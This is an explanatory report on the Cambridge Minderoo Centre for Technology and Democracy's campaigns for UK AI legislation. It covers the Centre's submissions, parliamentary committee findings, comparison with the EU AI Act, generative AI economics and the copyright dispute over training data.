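# The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's policy work on AI regulation

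## The Centre and the laws it seeks to change

The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy is a group of academic researchers at the University of Cambridge who study how societies govern digital technology. They start from the political position, stated on the Centre's homepage, that technology companies have accumulated power without enough control and that this threatens democracy and the natural environment. Since 2022 the Centre has put much of its effort into artificial intelligence, particularly into persuading the UK government and Parliament to regulate AI by law.

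The Centre's proposals are easiest to understand alongside the UK and EU approaches to regulating AI. In a March 2023 white paper, the UK government left AI to existing regulators, who would apply five non-binding principles. The European Union instead passed a binding law, the AI Act.

### Origins, people and present status

John Naughton, technology columnist of the *Observer*, founded the Centre with Steven Connor, a professor of English. Naughton dates the founding to 2020. Connor directed Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), an interdisciplinary institute founded in 2001, which became the new Centre's host. The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, promised five years of funding. The new Centre formally launched in September 2021.

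Policy work was part of the Centre's plan from early on. In *The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (MCTD) at CRASSH*, the University of Cambridge described a programme that would study what digital technology means for constitutional democracy, supply evidence for policy, and help British news organisations cover technology better.

Gina Neff has led the Centre since its launch. She is a sociologist of work and data who came from the Oxford Internet Institute, as the Centre announced in *Professor Gina Neff appointed to lead the Minderoo Centre* (2021). She is still Executive Director, according to the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership's *Professor Gina Neff*, and is also professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London and deputy leader of Responsible AI UK, a £31 million research consortium.

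Ann Kristin Glenster, a Cambridge-trained lawyer who specialises in data protection and intellectual property, supplied the legal expertise. She joined as Senior Policy Advisor on Technology Governance and Law and wrote the Centre's response to the 2023 white paper. Her page at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, *Professor Ann Kristin Glenster*, now lists her as a former "Co/Deputy Director" of the Minderoo Centre. She has since founded LOGOS, a research initiative at CRASSH, and runs the Glenlead Centre, a separate group of independent researchers.

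As of December 2026, the Centre is still active under its original name, with a programme of events for the autumn term. On 20 July 2026 it joined the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership (CISL), which works with companies on environmental and social questions. CISL called this a "move" in *Bringing responsible AI and business leadership together* (2026) and gave the Centre a CISL email address, but did not mention the Centre's old host, CRASSH, so it is unclear whether any formal tie between them remains.

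The Centre and CISL are a slightly odd pairing. The Centre's researchers still warn about the power of technology companies, while CISL wants to help businesses through what it calls the AI transition. Many of those businesses presumably buy AI rather than sell it, and may welcome clear rules. Even so, the Centre now has to keep a business audience as well as a political one.

### The funder

The Minderoo Foundation has funded the Centre from the beginning. Social TV, in *Minderoo Foundation launches $14 million global 'Tech Impact Network'*, reported initial grants of AU$20 million for five university centres in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Cambridge's was the first of the five to open. The Foundation renewed its support in July 2026 with £3 million over three years, announced alongside the CISL partnership.

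The Centre shares a name with the Minderoo Foundation, a general philanthropy whose programmes run from early childhood to tropical forests. Since late 2025 the Foundation has run its own AI campaign, SafeAI, directed at the Australian government. In *8 things to know about artificial intelligence*, the Foundation describes commissioning opinion research and bringing experts to Parliament House in Canberra in May 2026. Almost two-thirds of the Australians in its latest survey thought AI was moving too fast. Given a choice between minimal and strict rules, 69 per cent chose strict ones, even if they hindered innovation. None of this is the Centre's work, and SafeAI's statements are not evidence of the Centre's views.

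The Centre calls itself independent, and some facts support its independence from its funder. Its researchers work inside a university, and by 2024 they also had money from other sources. The Centre's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024) lists UK public research funders, the EU's Horizon Europe programme and the International Committee of the Red Cross.

The Foundation has, however, had a seat on the Centre's advisory board. The head of its technology programme was one of nine members in 2021-22, and the acting head of Impact Missions, the division that now houses the Foundation's AI work, was one of seven in 2023-24. The board advises the Centre rather than managing it, and academics and journalists filled most of the other seats. But neither annual report explains what the board can decide, or whether the Foundation has any say over research topics or drafts. Outsiders therefore have to judge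 the Centre's independence from its own description and its university setting, because there are no published terms to check.

The Foundation argues that Australians will benefit from AI only if they can trust it, and that creators deserve a fair deal when companies train models on their work. The Centre argues much the same in Britain. It made the case about trust in 2023, two years before SafeAI began, so it can hardly have taken the idea from that campaign. A simpler explanation for the overlap is that a foundation tends to fund people it already agrees with. That is a reason to test the Centre's arguments on their merits, though it is not a sign of interference.

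### How a research centre can reach the law

The Centre can only supply arguments to people who can make or amend laws, and the form it chooses for those arguments affects who has to read them.

Written evidence goes to a parliamentary committee that has issued a call for views. The committee normally publishes the evidence, may invite some contributors to speak, and then writes a report with recommendations. The government has to respond to the report, customarily within two months, but it can reject every recommendation and does not have to reply to individual witnesses.

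Written evidence can also give members material for questioning. In one session that UK Parliament published, Baroness Chakrabarti read a sentence from a government department's own submission back to the witness and pressed the point. DECaDE's *Government Response to Lords' Inquiry on AI and Copyright* follows a recent case from evidence to a change in the government's position. The research centre gave evidence to a Lords committee, the committee reported, and ministers then confirmed in May 2026 that they no longer had a preferred option on copyright and AI training. Many rightsholders had pushed in the same direction, so the change can't be attributed to any single submission.

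The Centre's best-documented success with a committee came before its main AI work. In autumn 2021 the chair of the joint committee examining the draft Online Safety Bill approached the Centre to propose a joint workshop. Thirty-two people attended, including committee members, officials, company staff and campaigners, and the Centre then submitted a report as written evidence. In its *Annual report 2021-2022* the Centre states that the committee took up many of its recommendations, including clearer definitions of harm and clarity about the regulator's powers. This is the Centre's own account, and other witnesses may well have asked for the same things. Still, being approached by a committee puts a research group in a far better position than submitting evidence unasked.

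In a government consultation, by contrast, a department or regulator asks the public about a proposal it has already drafted. Respondents answer its questions, often after ministers have settled the broad direction, but they have some legal protection. English courts expect a public body that consults to do so while its plans can still change and to consider the answers conscientiously, though officials can still disagree with them.

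The Centre uses "written evidence" as a title for both consultation responses and submissions to parliamentary committees. Its *Written evidence submitted to Office for Artificial Intelligence on AI regulation* (2023) was a consultation response, because the Office was a government unit, not a parliamentary committee.

The authors choose a policy brief's subject and timing, but nobody has to reply to it, so it depends on press coverage and personal contact to get attention. Several trade publications reported on the Centre's 2023 brief on generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound, video or code on instruction). In January 2024 Neff took part in the Secretary of State's consultation with civil society groups on the white paper. Outsiders cannot tell whether the brief helped her get a place there.

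A draft bill is the most substantive kind of proposal but has the least official standing. Drafting one means settling the definitions, duties and remedies that a brief can leave vague, so critics can see exactly what is proposed. But it remains a private document until a member of either House introduces it, and even then it will rarely become law without government support, since ministers control most of the time in the Commons. More realistically, a later government, or an opposition member amending another bill, can borrow its clauses.

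The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy has used all four forms. Its main AI outputs since 2022 include:

- March 2022: a report on AI and women's working lives, with the OECD, UNESCO and the Inter-American Development Bank.
- June 2023: the response to the white paper consultation.
- October 2023: the policy brief on generative AI, with Cambridge's Bennett Institute for Public Policy and ai@cam.
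- Early 2024: evidence to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, on the bulk copying of web pages.
- April 2024: a draft bill on AI and employment, with the Trades Union Congress.
- Spring 2024: an open letter seeking a cross-party agreement on generative AI in elections.
- November 2025: a report on generative AI and the novel, which Lacy (2025), the Centre's policy manager, announced on the 20th.

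### The 2023 white paper

The UK government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* in March 2023. It proposed no AI law and no AI regulator. Existing regulators would instead apply five principles within their own fields:

1. Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably, and the organisations responsible should keep identifying and managing the risks.
2. Transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when an organisation is using AI and, to a degree that fits the risk, how the system reaches its decisions.
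3. Fairness: AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unlawfully or produce unfair market outcomes.
4. Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage of its life.
5. Contestability and redress: people should have a way to challenge a harmful decision or outcome.

When a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, the Financial Conduct Authority already supervises how the bank treats its customers, the Information Commissioner's Office enforces the rules on personal data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission deals with discrimination. Under the white paper, each would apply the fairness principle in its own work using its existing powers, with no new power to inspect or fine. If a harm fell between their remits, the principles alone would not oblige any of them to act. The government saw the danger of gaps and inconsistency, and promised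 central functions to monitor the system, assess risks across the economy and help regulators coordinate.

Ministers gave several reasons for not legislating at first. They feared that rigid requirements would burden companies, especially small ones, and hold back innovation. They thought the technology was changing too fast for detailed rules to stay accurate. And since much existing law already covered AI, they preferred to let regulators try out the principles and to fill any gaps that appeared in practice.

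The white paper said the government expected to legislate after the trial period, placing regulators under a duty to have regard to the principles. Regulators would have to consider the principles but not follow or enforce them. The government might drop even this plan if regulators managed well without the duty. The Centre wanted the principles themselves to be mandatory.

More than three years later, under a different government, the question was still open. In a Lords debate in January 2026, the minister said the government was prepared to take further action on AI but would not speculate about legislation (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). That June, a speaker in the Lords asked when ministers would open a consultation on AI regulation, and whether they would consider rules for the development of AI as well as its use (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

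### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for and attaches heavier duties to riskier uses. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and certain kinds of harmful manipulation; these bans have applied since 2 February 2025. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or serves as a safety component in a regulated product. Their providers must manage risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and show that the system conforms to the Act before they sell it. Since 2 August 2026, companies have also had to meet disclosure duties, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot and labelling deepfakes. Most other systems, such as spam filters, face almost no new requirements. Separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models on which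 other companies build products, have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026 for most uses listed in the Act and in August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. They also agreed to ban AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. The postponed duties are the part of the Act closest to the compulsory risk assessments that the Centre called for in the UK in 2023, so there is still little European experience of how well such duties work.

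## Binding law instead of voluntary principles

The Centre asked for an AI law before the government published its white paper. In October 2022 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into how the UK should govern AI. Ann Kristin Glenster prepared the Centre's evidence, which the Centre announced on 11 January 2023, two months before ministers published their five principles. She then wrote a second submission in response to the white paper. Both submissions call for enforceable duties.

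### The January 2023 evidence

*How can the use and governance of artificial intelligence be more transparent?* (2023), by the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, makes six recommendations. The first is a binding statutory framework for the use of AI, and the other five would supply much of that framework's content.

Two of the proposed requirements concern explanations. An organisation using AI would have to explain to regulators how the system uses data and how it may affect individuals, including their privacy and civil liberties. It would also have to tell those individuals how it uses their personal data and how the system may affect them. A regulator can compare thousands of decisions and find a pattern of discrimination that no single applicant could see. An individual mostly needs to know that a system was involved and what counted against them, since otherwise they have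 nothing to challenge.

The fourth recommendation is compulsory data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping no more personal data than a task requires. Organisations would have to anonymise data, or replace names with codes, whenever possible. This recommendation probably adds the least to existing law, because UK data protection law already contains a minimisation principle. It can also hinder fairness, because an organisation that has deleted every record of ethnicity or disability will struggle to check whether its system treats people worse on those grounds.

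Fifth, the Centre wanted a mandatory complaints procedure under an independent ombudsman, who could fine organisations and award compensation to individuals. People can usually complain to an ombudsman free of charge and without a lawyer, a large advantage over going to court. The power to fine is less common, because ombudsmen normally settle individual disputes and leave punishment to regulators. An office that did both would have to be neutral between the parties while also policing one of them.

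The last recommendation is a statutory code of conduct giving researchers access to data on how organisations use AI. The Centre's own staff would benefit, but the reasoning is sound enough, because without a legal right of access, outsiders can study only what companies choose to show them.

The January duties all fall on "users" of AI, meaning the organisations that deploy it. This leaves a gap when a council or small firm buys a system it cannot inspect.

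### The June 2023 response

In its response to the white paper, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy extended its demands from organisations that use AI to those that develop it. Both would have to meet transparency and explainability standards and publish risk assessments. Publication would let a journalist or a claimant's adviser check what an organisation knew about a danger before it went ahead. It would also give organisations a reason to write assessments too vague to be used against them, so someone would still need the power to reject bad ones.

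The response also opposed the "duty to have regard" that ministers were considering as legal backing for their principles. The duty would have required regulators to consider the principles but placed no new obligation on companies. The Centre instead proposed mandatory safety by design, which would require developers to look for likely harms while building a system and deal with them before release.

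Safety by design is easier to require of a single-purpose product than of a general-purpose model. James Drayson, who runs the British AI company Locai Labs, said in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) that nobody yet knows all the risks of very general models, and that each company currently decides for itself which tests to run before deployment. He and the two other witnesses nonetheless agreed that developers of these foundation models should have specific obligations to avoid risks to human rights.

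The Centre also said that the central functions promised in the white paper would need clear mandates and resources, and that the people monitoring the system should take evidence from civil society and academia as well as industry. Including civil society is sensible because a person harmed by a faulty system is more likely to go to an advice charity than to the company that built it.

Both submissions went to UK bodies, which are the main audience for the Centre's published evidence on AI.

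### Testing the argument for statute

Reconstructed from the two submissions, the argument has three premises:

1. Firms have weak incentives to follow principles that nobody can enforce.
2. Regulators can act only within the powers that Parliament has given them.
3. People harmed by AI systems need a route to redress.

If all three hold, Parliament should put both the principles and the means of enforcing them into law.

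The main alternative is to strengthen the existing sectoral approach. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with contributors from industry, academia and civil society, makes a good case for this. AI raises different problems in a hospital than in a bank, and the regulator that already knows the field is best placed to judge them. The technology also changes quickly, so Parliament should leave thresholds and testing methods to expert bodies that can revise them. Any early bill should cover only the most capable models and the companies with the money to comply.

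The first premise is true of the principles, but firms also face other pressures. A lender whose software discriminates is already breaking equality law, whatever the status of the white paper. Firms also need customers, and Ginny Badanes of Microsoft told the human rights committee that people will not use technology they do not trust, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 major companies made voluntary safety commitments, including a promise to define intolerable levels of risk. The Tony Blair Institute called these commitments sensible and warned that not all would translate easily into law.

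Voluntary principles become a problem when safety is expensive and no existing law applies. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). This was an appeal to their conscience. A month earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) noted that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block them, and that developers work with the government's AI Security Institute only voluntarily.

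Several regulators have partly disagreed with the Centre's second premise. Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission warned the human rights committee in February 2026 that statutory powers alone would not be enough, and that they needed more money and closer cooperation, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. At least 13 UK regulators have some responsibility for AI. The Tony Blair Institute noted that by September 2024 the government had given regulators £10 million to build up their AI capabilities, compared with £400 million for the institute that tests advanced models.

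Narayan (2026), a minister, made a similar point in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, recalling that Parliament's early laws on child labour in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Parliament did not create an inspectorate until 1833, and it had only four inspectors for thousands of mills. The example shows why a law needs enforcement, but it is a poor argument against passing one, since the inspectors needed a law to enforce.

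The three regulators who gave evidence also have established powers in their own fields, so their experience is a poor guide to areas without a regulator. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of AI and data, listed several such areas in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025): employment, recruitment, and the administration of benefits and tax. Extra funding for regulators would not help there, because there is no regulator to receive it. Very few rules apply to developing, selling or buying AI outside safety fields such as medicine. The Tony Blair Institute accepted much of this and added that educational technology has no regulator either and that some companies in the AI supply chain may need new obligations.

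The third premise is hard to dispute, but it does not show that the UK needs a new ombudsman. Courts, tribunals and existing ombudsmen already hear complaints about decisions made with AI. They cannot help people who don't know that AI was involved. Kay Firth-Butterfield, an AI ethics adviser and barrister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that failing to tell people takes away their right to a remedy. Even people who know may not be able to find anyone to hold responsible. Badanes said responsibility for a harmful output should lie "where there's meaningful control", which might mean with the developer, the deployer or a malicious user. The ombudsman in the Centre's January proposal would have jurisdiction only over users, so it would sometimes pursue the wrong party.

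Sarah Kiden of Responsible AI UK, which Neff helps to lead, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the UK need not rush, since it is sometimes good to be second. The EU's decision to postpone its duties for high-risk AI lends her argument some support. But even if the UK waits to copy another country's detailed rules, it does not have to leave whole fields without a regulator in the meantime.

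The Centre therefore has a strong case for statutory duties of disclosure and for giving some body jurisdiction over the gaps in existing regulation. Its case for a comprehensive framework is weaker, because Parliament could close the gaps one at a time and leave alone the regulators that already work, as the Tony Blair Institute would prefer. The two positions overlap, since an Act can set a general duty and let sectoral regulators write the detail. They still differ on whether every organisation using AI should be under the same duties, and the answer depends on how many gaps there are and how soon Parliament would address each one.

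### A worked example: the wrongly flagged claimant

In an invented example, Marta claims benefits and works irregular hours for two employers. The benefits department uses an automated system to score claims for fraud risk, and it treats her second wage as undeclared income and flags her claim. An official opens the file, accepts the flag and suspends her payments. The letter she receives mentions a review of her claim but not the automated system.

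The white paper's principles of transparency, fairness and contestability all cover Marta's case, but a regulator has to apply them, and none supervises benefits administration. The Information Commissioner's Office could look at how the department handled her data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission at whether the system discriminated, but neither decides whether she should be paid. Otherwise, the department that made the mistake has to apply the principles itself. Computer Weekly reported that when the human rights committee pressed Narayan on who was responsible for AI ethics across government, he replied that he was "definitely not responsible for public service deployment of AI", which is the responsibility of individual departments.

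Marta has older remedies. She can ask the department to reconsider a decision on her entitlement and then appeal to an independent tribunal, which can restore her benefit. But she generally cannot appeal against a suspension, so she may have to wait for a final decision while her rent falls due. The tribunal will then consider her entitlement, but it has no general power to make the department repair the software, so the next claimant with two jobs may get the same letter.

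Data protection law offers extra safeguards against automated decisions, including the chance to contest them, but only where no human was meaningfully involved. The department would argue that the official who opened the file counted as meaningful involvement. The Joint Committee on Human Rights has since asked for clearer law on this point, arguing that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" is not enough. Birtwistle told the same committee that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 had made it easier to make automated decisions without people's consent.

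Under the Centre's proposals, the department would have to tell Marta how it had used her data and how the system could affect her. Her adviser could look up the published risk assessment and check whether it covered people with two jobs. A developer with a safety-by-design duty should have tested for this ordinary situation before the system went live. If the error still got through, the ombudsman could compensate Marta for the weeks she went without money, and a regulator with access to the system's records could find the other people it had wrongly flagged.

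None of the Centre's recommendations would restart Marta's payments while the ombudsman investigated. A fine on a government department mostly moves public money around. The department would also argue, with some justification, that explaining its fraud checks in full would teach people how to evade them, so Parliament would have to decide how much it could withhold. The Centre's scheme would do most to help Marta find out what happened and get the system corrected. She would still need the tribunal to get the benefit itself.

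### What the committees concluded

The Commons committee, by then renamed the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, first reported on AI in August 2023. Its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), set out twelve challenges for policymakers, including bias, privacy and the opacity of AI systems. The committee recommended a tightly focused AI bill in the next session of Parliament, partly because the government already expected to need a statutory duty to have regard. It therefore wanted legislation partly to support an arrangement that the Centre wanted to replace. The King's Speech that November contained no such bill.

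The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), was more cautious. In May, as Parliament broke up for a general election, the committee advised the next government to be ready to legislate if existing regulators, existing law and companies' voluntary commitments proved inadequate. It also judged the £10 million for regulators clearly insufficient. Its position on legislation was closer to the Tony Blair Institute's than to the Centre's. Even the firmer recommendation of 2023 is hard to credit to the Centre, since other witnesses also wanted legislation and the committee asked for something much narrower than a comprehensive framework.

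The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has equal numbers of MPs and peers, later came much closer to the Centre's view. It opened its inquiry in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the committee called the existing law "patchy and confused" and asked for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. It objected in particular that developers can pass liability on to the often weaker organisations that deploy their systems.

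Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 recommendations from the committee. Several resemble what the Centre sought three years earlier, including compulsory transparency and an independent statutory body to hear people's concerns. Others go further than either of the Centre's submissions. The committee would ban some uses of AI, after a public consultation on which ones, and require advance approval for others that carry a high risk of harming human rights. It would also scale duties to risk, with lighter rules for low-risk systems, which partly addresses the worry about burdening small firms.

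The government's reply was due by 14 November. On 17 November, Neff and the heads or senior staff of nine campaign and legal groups wrote to the Prime Minister to complain that it had not appeared. In their letter, published on 1 December as Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), they ask for an AI bill with mandatory obligations across the AI lifecycle, prohibitions on uses incompatible with human rights, and a properly resourced independent regulator. They also want the UK to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, and they oppose any exemption that would weaken protection. Neff signed as the Centre's Executive Director, so the Centre now publicly supports bans and a dedicated regulator as well as the disclosure and redress it wanted in 2023.

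The government had replied by the time the letter went online. Its response of 20 November emphasised the continuing role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This was essentially the position of the white paper, which a different party's government had issued.

### UK legislation in December 2026

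The UK still has no general AI Act, and the government has set no date for one. In September 2024 ministers were drafting a bill to make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and to make the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, independent of its department. A year later Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that even the consultation on the bill had reportedly slipped into 2026. He also expected the bill to be too narrow to deal with systems already in use, such as ChatGPT.

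Some members of the governing party think a broader law is inevitable. The Labour peer Baroness Alexander told the Lords in June 2026, "Cross-sectoral regulation will come. The question is simply: when?" (Parallel Parliament). In a letter to a Commons committee chair that September, Narayan (2026) said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

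Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister in the summer of 2026, has indicated that countries should agree on common principles for AI before passing further national legislation. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee of Commons committee chairs that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit in November 2027. Business Quarter reported that the compact would cover human oversight, transparency and incident reporting by developers, independent evaluation of risks, and steering AI towards beneficial uses. Burnham accepted that governments might need to start on safeguards before the summit.

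In the meantime, ministers are using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities, to address AI risks. The Cabinet Office announced in October that it would explore using the bill and the wider cyber regime to deal with AI systems that escape human control. It is also considering how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new government clause that would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

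Powers like these would be binding, as the Centre wanted, and would fill part of the gap before release that the human rights committee found. But their purpose is security. Burnham has acknowledged that the bill does not fully address the wider challenges of AI, and ministers have not proposed using it to create an ombudsman or to give someone in Marta's position a right to an explanation.

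## Generative AI, economic growth and copyright

The Centre's 2023 submissions defended AI law mainly as a way to protect people. In October of that year, it added an economic argument. In the policy brief *Generative AI*, Glenster and Gilbert (2023) compared the technology's importance to that of the web and asked how the UK could use it to become more productive. Their answer included an AI Bill. Sam Gilbert was a researcher at the Bennett Institute, one of the Centre's partners on the brief.

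They set aside the debate about whether a superintelligent machine could threaten human survival, because the government's Frontier AI Taskforce was already working on AI safety. That is reasonable in a paper about productivity, but it means they did not design their bill for the dangers of the most capable models, which ministers later prioritised.

### Where the UK could compete

Glenster and Gilbert divided the generative AI industry into four layers:

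| Layer | Examples in 2023 | Source of value | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world uses | Businesses, public bodies and individuals automating tasks | Productivity gains | Subscriptions |
| Applications | ChatGPT, Harvey, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Subscriptions, advertising | Fees to model providers |
| Foundation models | GPT-4, Midjourney | Fees from application developers | Computing, research |
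| Infrastructure | Nvidia chips, Microsoft's Azure cloud | Hardware sales, service fees | Energy, materials, research |

A law firm might subscribe to Harvey, which helps lawyers with research and drafting. Harvey pays OpenAI a small fee each time it sends a request to a GPT model, and OpenAI pays for the computing that produces the answer. Costs are far higher in the bottom two layers than in the top two.

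Policy discussion at the time centred on whether the UK could lead the world in foundation models, which Glenster and Gilbert thought unrealistic. A developer needed thousands of Nvidia chips, which cost $10,000 each. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had no suitable clusters of chips in the UK, and the £900 million public supercomputer that ministers had announced would not open until 2026. The UK venture capital market was worth $31 billion in 2022, compared with $235 billion in the United States, and the UK had no technology giant that could fund a model itself.

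The venture capital gap is smaller relative to the size of the two economies, since America's was roughly eight times larger, so British investors were not unusually timid. But a large model costs about as much to train in either country, so the absolute sum matters more and the brief's conclusion stands. DeepMind is another example of the problem, since the UK had produced one of the world's leading AI laboratories but Google had owned it since 2014.

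Glenster and Gilbert also doubted that British leadership in generative AI would be worth much. Most developers had trained their models on the same public data, and Meta was letting businesses use Llama 2 commercially instead of paying to build their own model, so a leading British developer might have struggled to charge for its work.

They preferred to spread AI applications through the economy. Application companies need less capital and could build on British strengths in finance, health and cybersecurity. More importantly, they expected the largest gains to come from many ordinary firms changing how they work, as happened with the assembly line, rather than from a few clever companies inventing products. Their best example was software, where AI tools were helping developers write code up to 55 per cent faster and letting untrained people build simple programs. They admitted that the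 previous 15 years of digital innovation had made no discernible difference to measured UK productivity, and that only a minority of firms used existing digital tools well.

Their economic proposals included:

- tax credits for any business that applies generative AI to its operations or builds products with it
- lobbying the large cloud companies to install clusters of AI chips in the UK, so that bodies such as the NHS could run models without sending sensitive data abroad
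- more generous tax relief for investors in early-stage application companies
- prizes for employees who find productive uses and share them
- new school, university and adult courses in using the tools and thinking critically about them

The tax credit is the most doubtful of these, because it would also pay firms for adopting tools they were going to buy anyway, and Glenster and Gilbert did not estimate its cost. They also left open whether the government should favour British suppliers and resist foreign takeovers or try to attract foreign entrepreneurs, though they acknowledged that it could not easily do both.

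The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was more ambitious about national capability. In *Large language models and generative AI*, published in February 2024, it asked the government to explore a "sovereign" language model for public services. It advised against building one from scratch, suggesting instead that the government commission a model from a developer and run it on secure government facilities. Glenster and Gilbert similarly wanted public bodies to run adapted models on British soil. The committee was more concerned with who controlled the model than the Centre's brief, which was mostly about how many firms would use one.

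The brief's caution about computing proved justified. A new government cancelled the planned supercomputer in Edinburgh in August 2024 and revived it the following June, though a smaller public machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened in 2025. Glenster and Gilbert thought it likely that a few dominant model providers would emerge and raise prices, but also plausible that competition would turn models into a cheap commodity. So far the second forecast has been more accurate, because the price of any given level of performance has fallen steeply. This helps their case for applications, since a British start-up can now buy much more capability for the same money.

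### How an AI Bill was meant to help business

Glenster and Gilbert thought weak law could slow adoption. Businesses might put off using a new tool because they could not tell how data protection, copyright and product safety law applied to it. The public might also reject AI it did not trust, and non-binding principles gave companies little commercial reason to earn that trust. An AI Bill would clarify who was liable at each stage between developer and user, and would make good conduct compulsory.

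The argument about legal uncertainty has more support. Many organisations had banned their staff from using generative AI for fear of leaking data or losing intellectual property, and clearer law might persuade some of them to allow it. The argument about trust fits less well with other facts in the same brief. ChatGPT reached 100 million users faster than TikTok, and some remote workers were using it without telling their employers, so people evidently adopt tools they have doubts about. Distrust probably matters more when an organisation uses AI to make decisions about people without giving them a choice.

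The brief also named overly restrictive law as a threat to adoption, so its argument supports only a well-drafted bill. Glenster and Gilbert described their bill in outline. It would put an ethical framework into law across several sectors and forbid high-risk uses that could seriously threaten human safety or violate fundamental ethical rules. Their example was the operation of critical infrastructure, where the EU allows AI subject to strict duties. Such a ban would need careful definition, because a power company might use a language model to control the grid, which is obviously dangerous, or merely to summarise maintenance reports.

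They also backed a central AI office to coordinate regulators, find gaps between them and make sure they enforced their rules. Three years later the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that no single body was coordinating AI regulation.

Glenster and Gilbert called the government's regulation by sector more concrete and pragmatic than the EU's single law, but described its five principles as "so vague as to be nearly vacuous". Both judgements can be right if regulators turn the principles into detailed rules, as the Competition and Markets Authority had begun to do for foundation models. Glenster and Gilbert doubted that every regulator had the resources or the legal remit to do the same.

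### The dispute over training data

Copyright was one of the legal uncertainties that worried them in 2023. To train a model, a developer normally copies a very large number of texts, images or recordings, many of them under copyright. Glenster, Hampton and colleagues (2025) explained in *AI, Copyright, and Productivity in the Creative Industries* why this is a problem in the UK. Copyright arises automatically when someone records an original work, and others need permission to copy it unless an exception applies. The UK's text and data mining exception lets people copy works for computer analysis, but only for research. On a plain reading of the law, commercial developers may not copy protected works from the internet without permission.

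In 2022 the government proposed a much broader exception, then abandoned it after fierce opposition from the creative industries. A working group of AI companies and rightsholders tried to write a voluntary code and failed to agree. In December 2024 a new government opened a consultation on four options, which the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) later listed as follows:

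- Option 0: leave the law as it is.
- Option 1: strengthen copyright so that developers need a licence in all cases.
- Option 2: create a broad data mining exception.
- Option 3: create an exception but let owners opt out, and require more transparency from developers.

Ministers preferred option 3. It resembles the EU's rule, under which a developer may train on a work unless the owner has reserved the rights.

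### The Centre's case against an opt-out

Glenster and her co-authors, including Gina Neff, published their report on 20 February 2025, five days before the consultation closed. They argued that uncertainty was hurting both industries, since creators could not plan and AI companies did not know what they were allowed to do.

The report puts the creative industries' contribution to the economy at £124.6 billion in 2022 and that of AI companies at £3.7 billion. The comparison is uneven because, according to the report's notes, the official definition of the creative industries includes software and computer services, while the AI figure counts only companies that produce AI, not businesses that use it. The creative sector is still very valuable, but these totals do not show which policy would produce more growth.

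Their practical objections to an opt-out are stronger. Nobody has a reliable technical way to tell every developer that a work is off limits, and small creators may lack the skills or time to use whatever system emerges. Owners also control only some copies of their work. An illustrator can reserve her rights on her own website, but the same picture may appear on a client's site or in an online shop. An opt-out also comes too late for works that developers have already used.

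Glenster and colleagues added that an opt-out reverses the normal burden, because copyright ordinarily applies without the owner having to claim it. This is true, though Parliament has created other exceptions where it thought the public benefit was large enough. They also feared that foreign companies would profit from British works without paying for them, and that an exception would disrupt the licensing deals developers had started to sign.

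Even so, they recommended only "caution" about any exception until the government had done a robust economic analysis. The Bennett School of Public Policy's publicity, *AI, copyright and the UK's creative industries* (2025), was firmer. It described the report as arguing that the government should "resist" letting companies take all works whose owners had not opted out.

The report also recommended that developers be required to disclose where their training data came from, since copyright owners who cannot see the data will struggle to prove copying. Glenster and colleagues wanted the government to encourage licensing deals, but warned that AI companies were setting the terms and that the deals did not acknowledge unlicensed training as an infringement. A large newspaper group can negotiate under those conditions much more easily than a freelance photographer.

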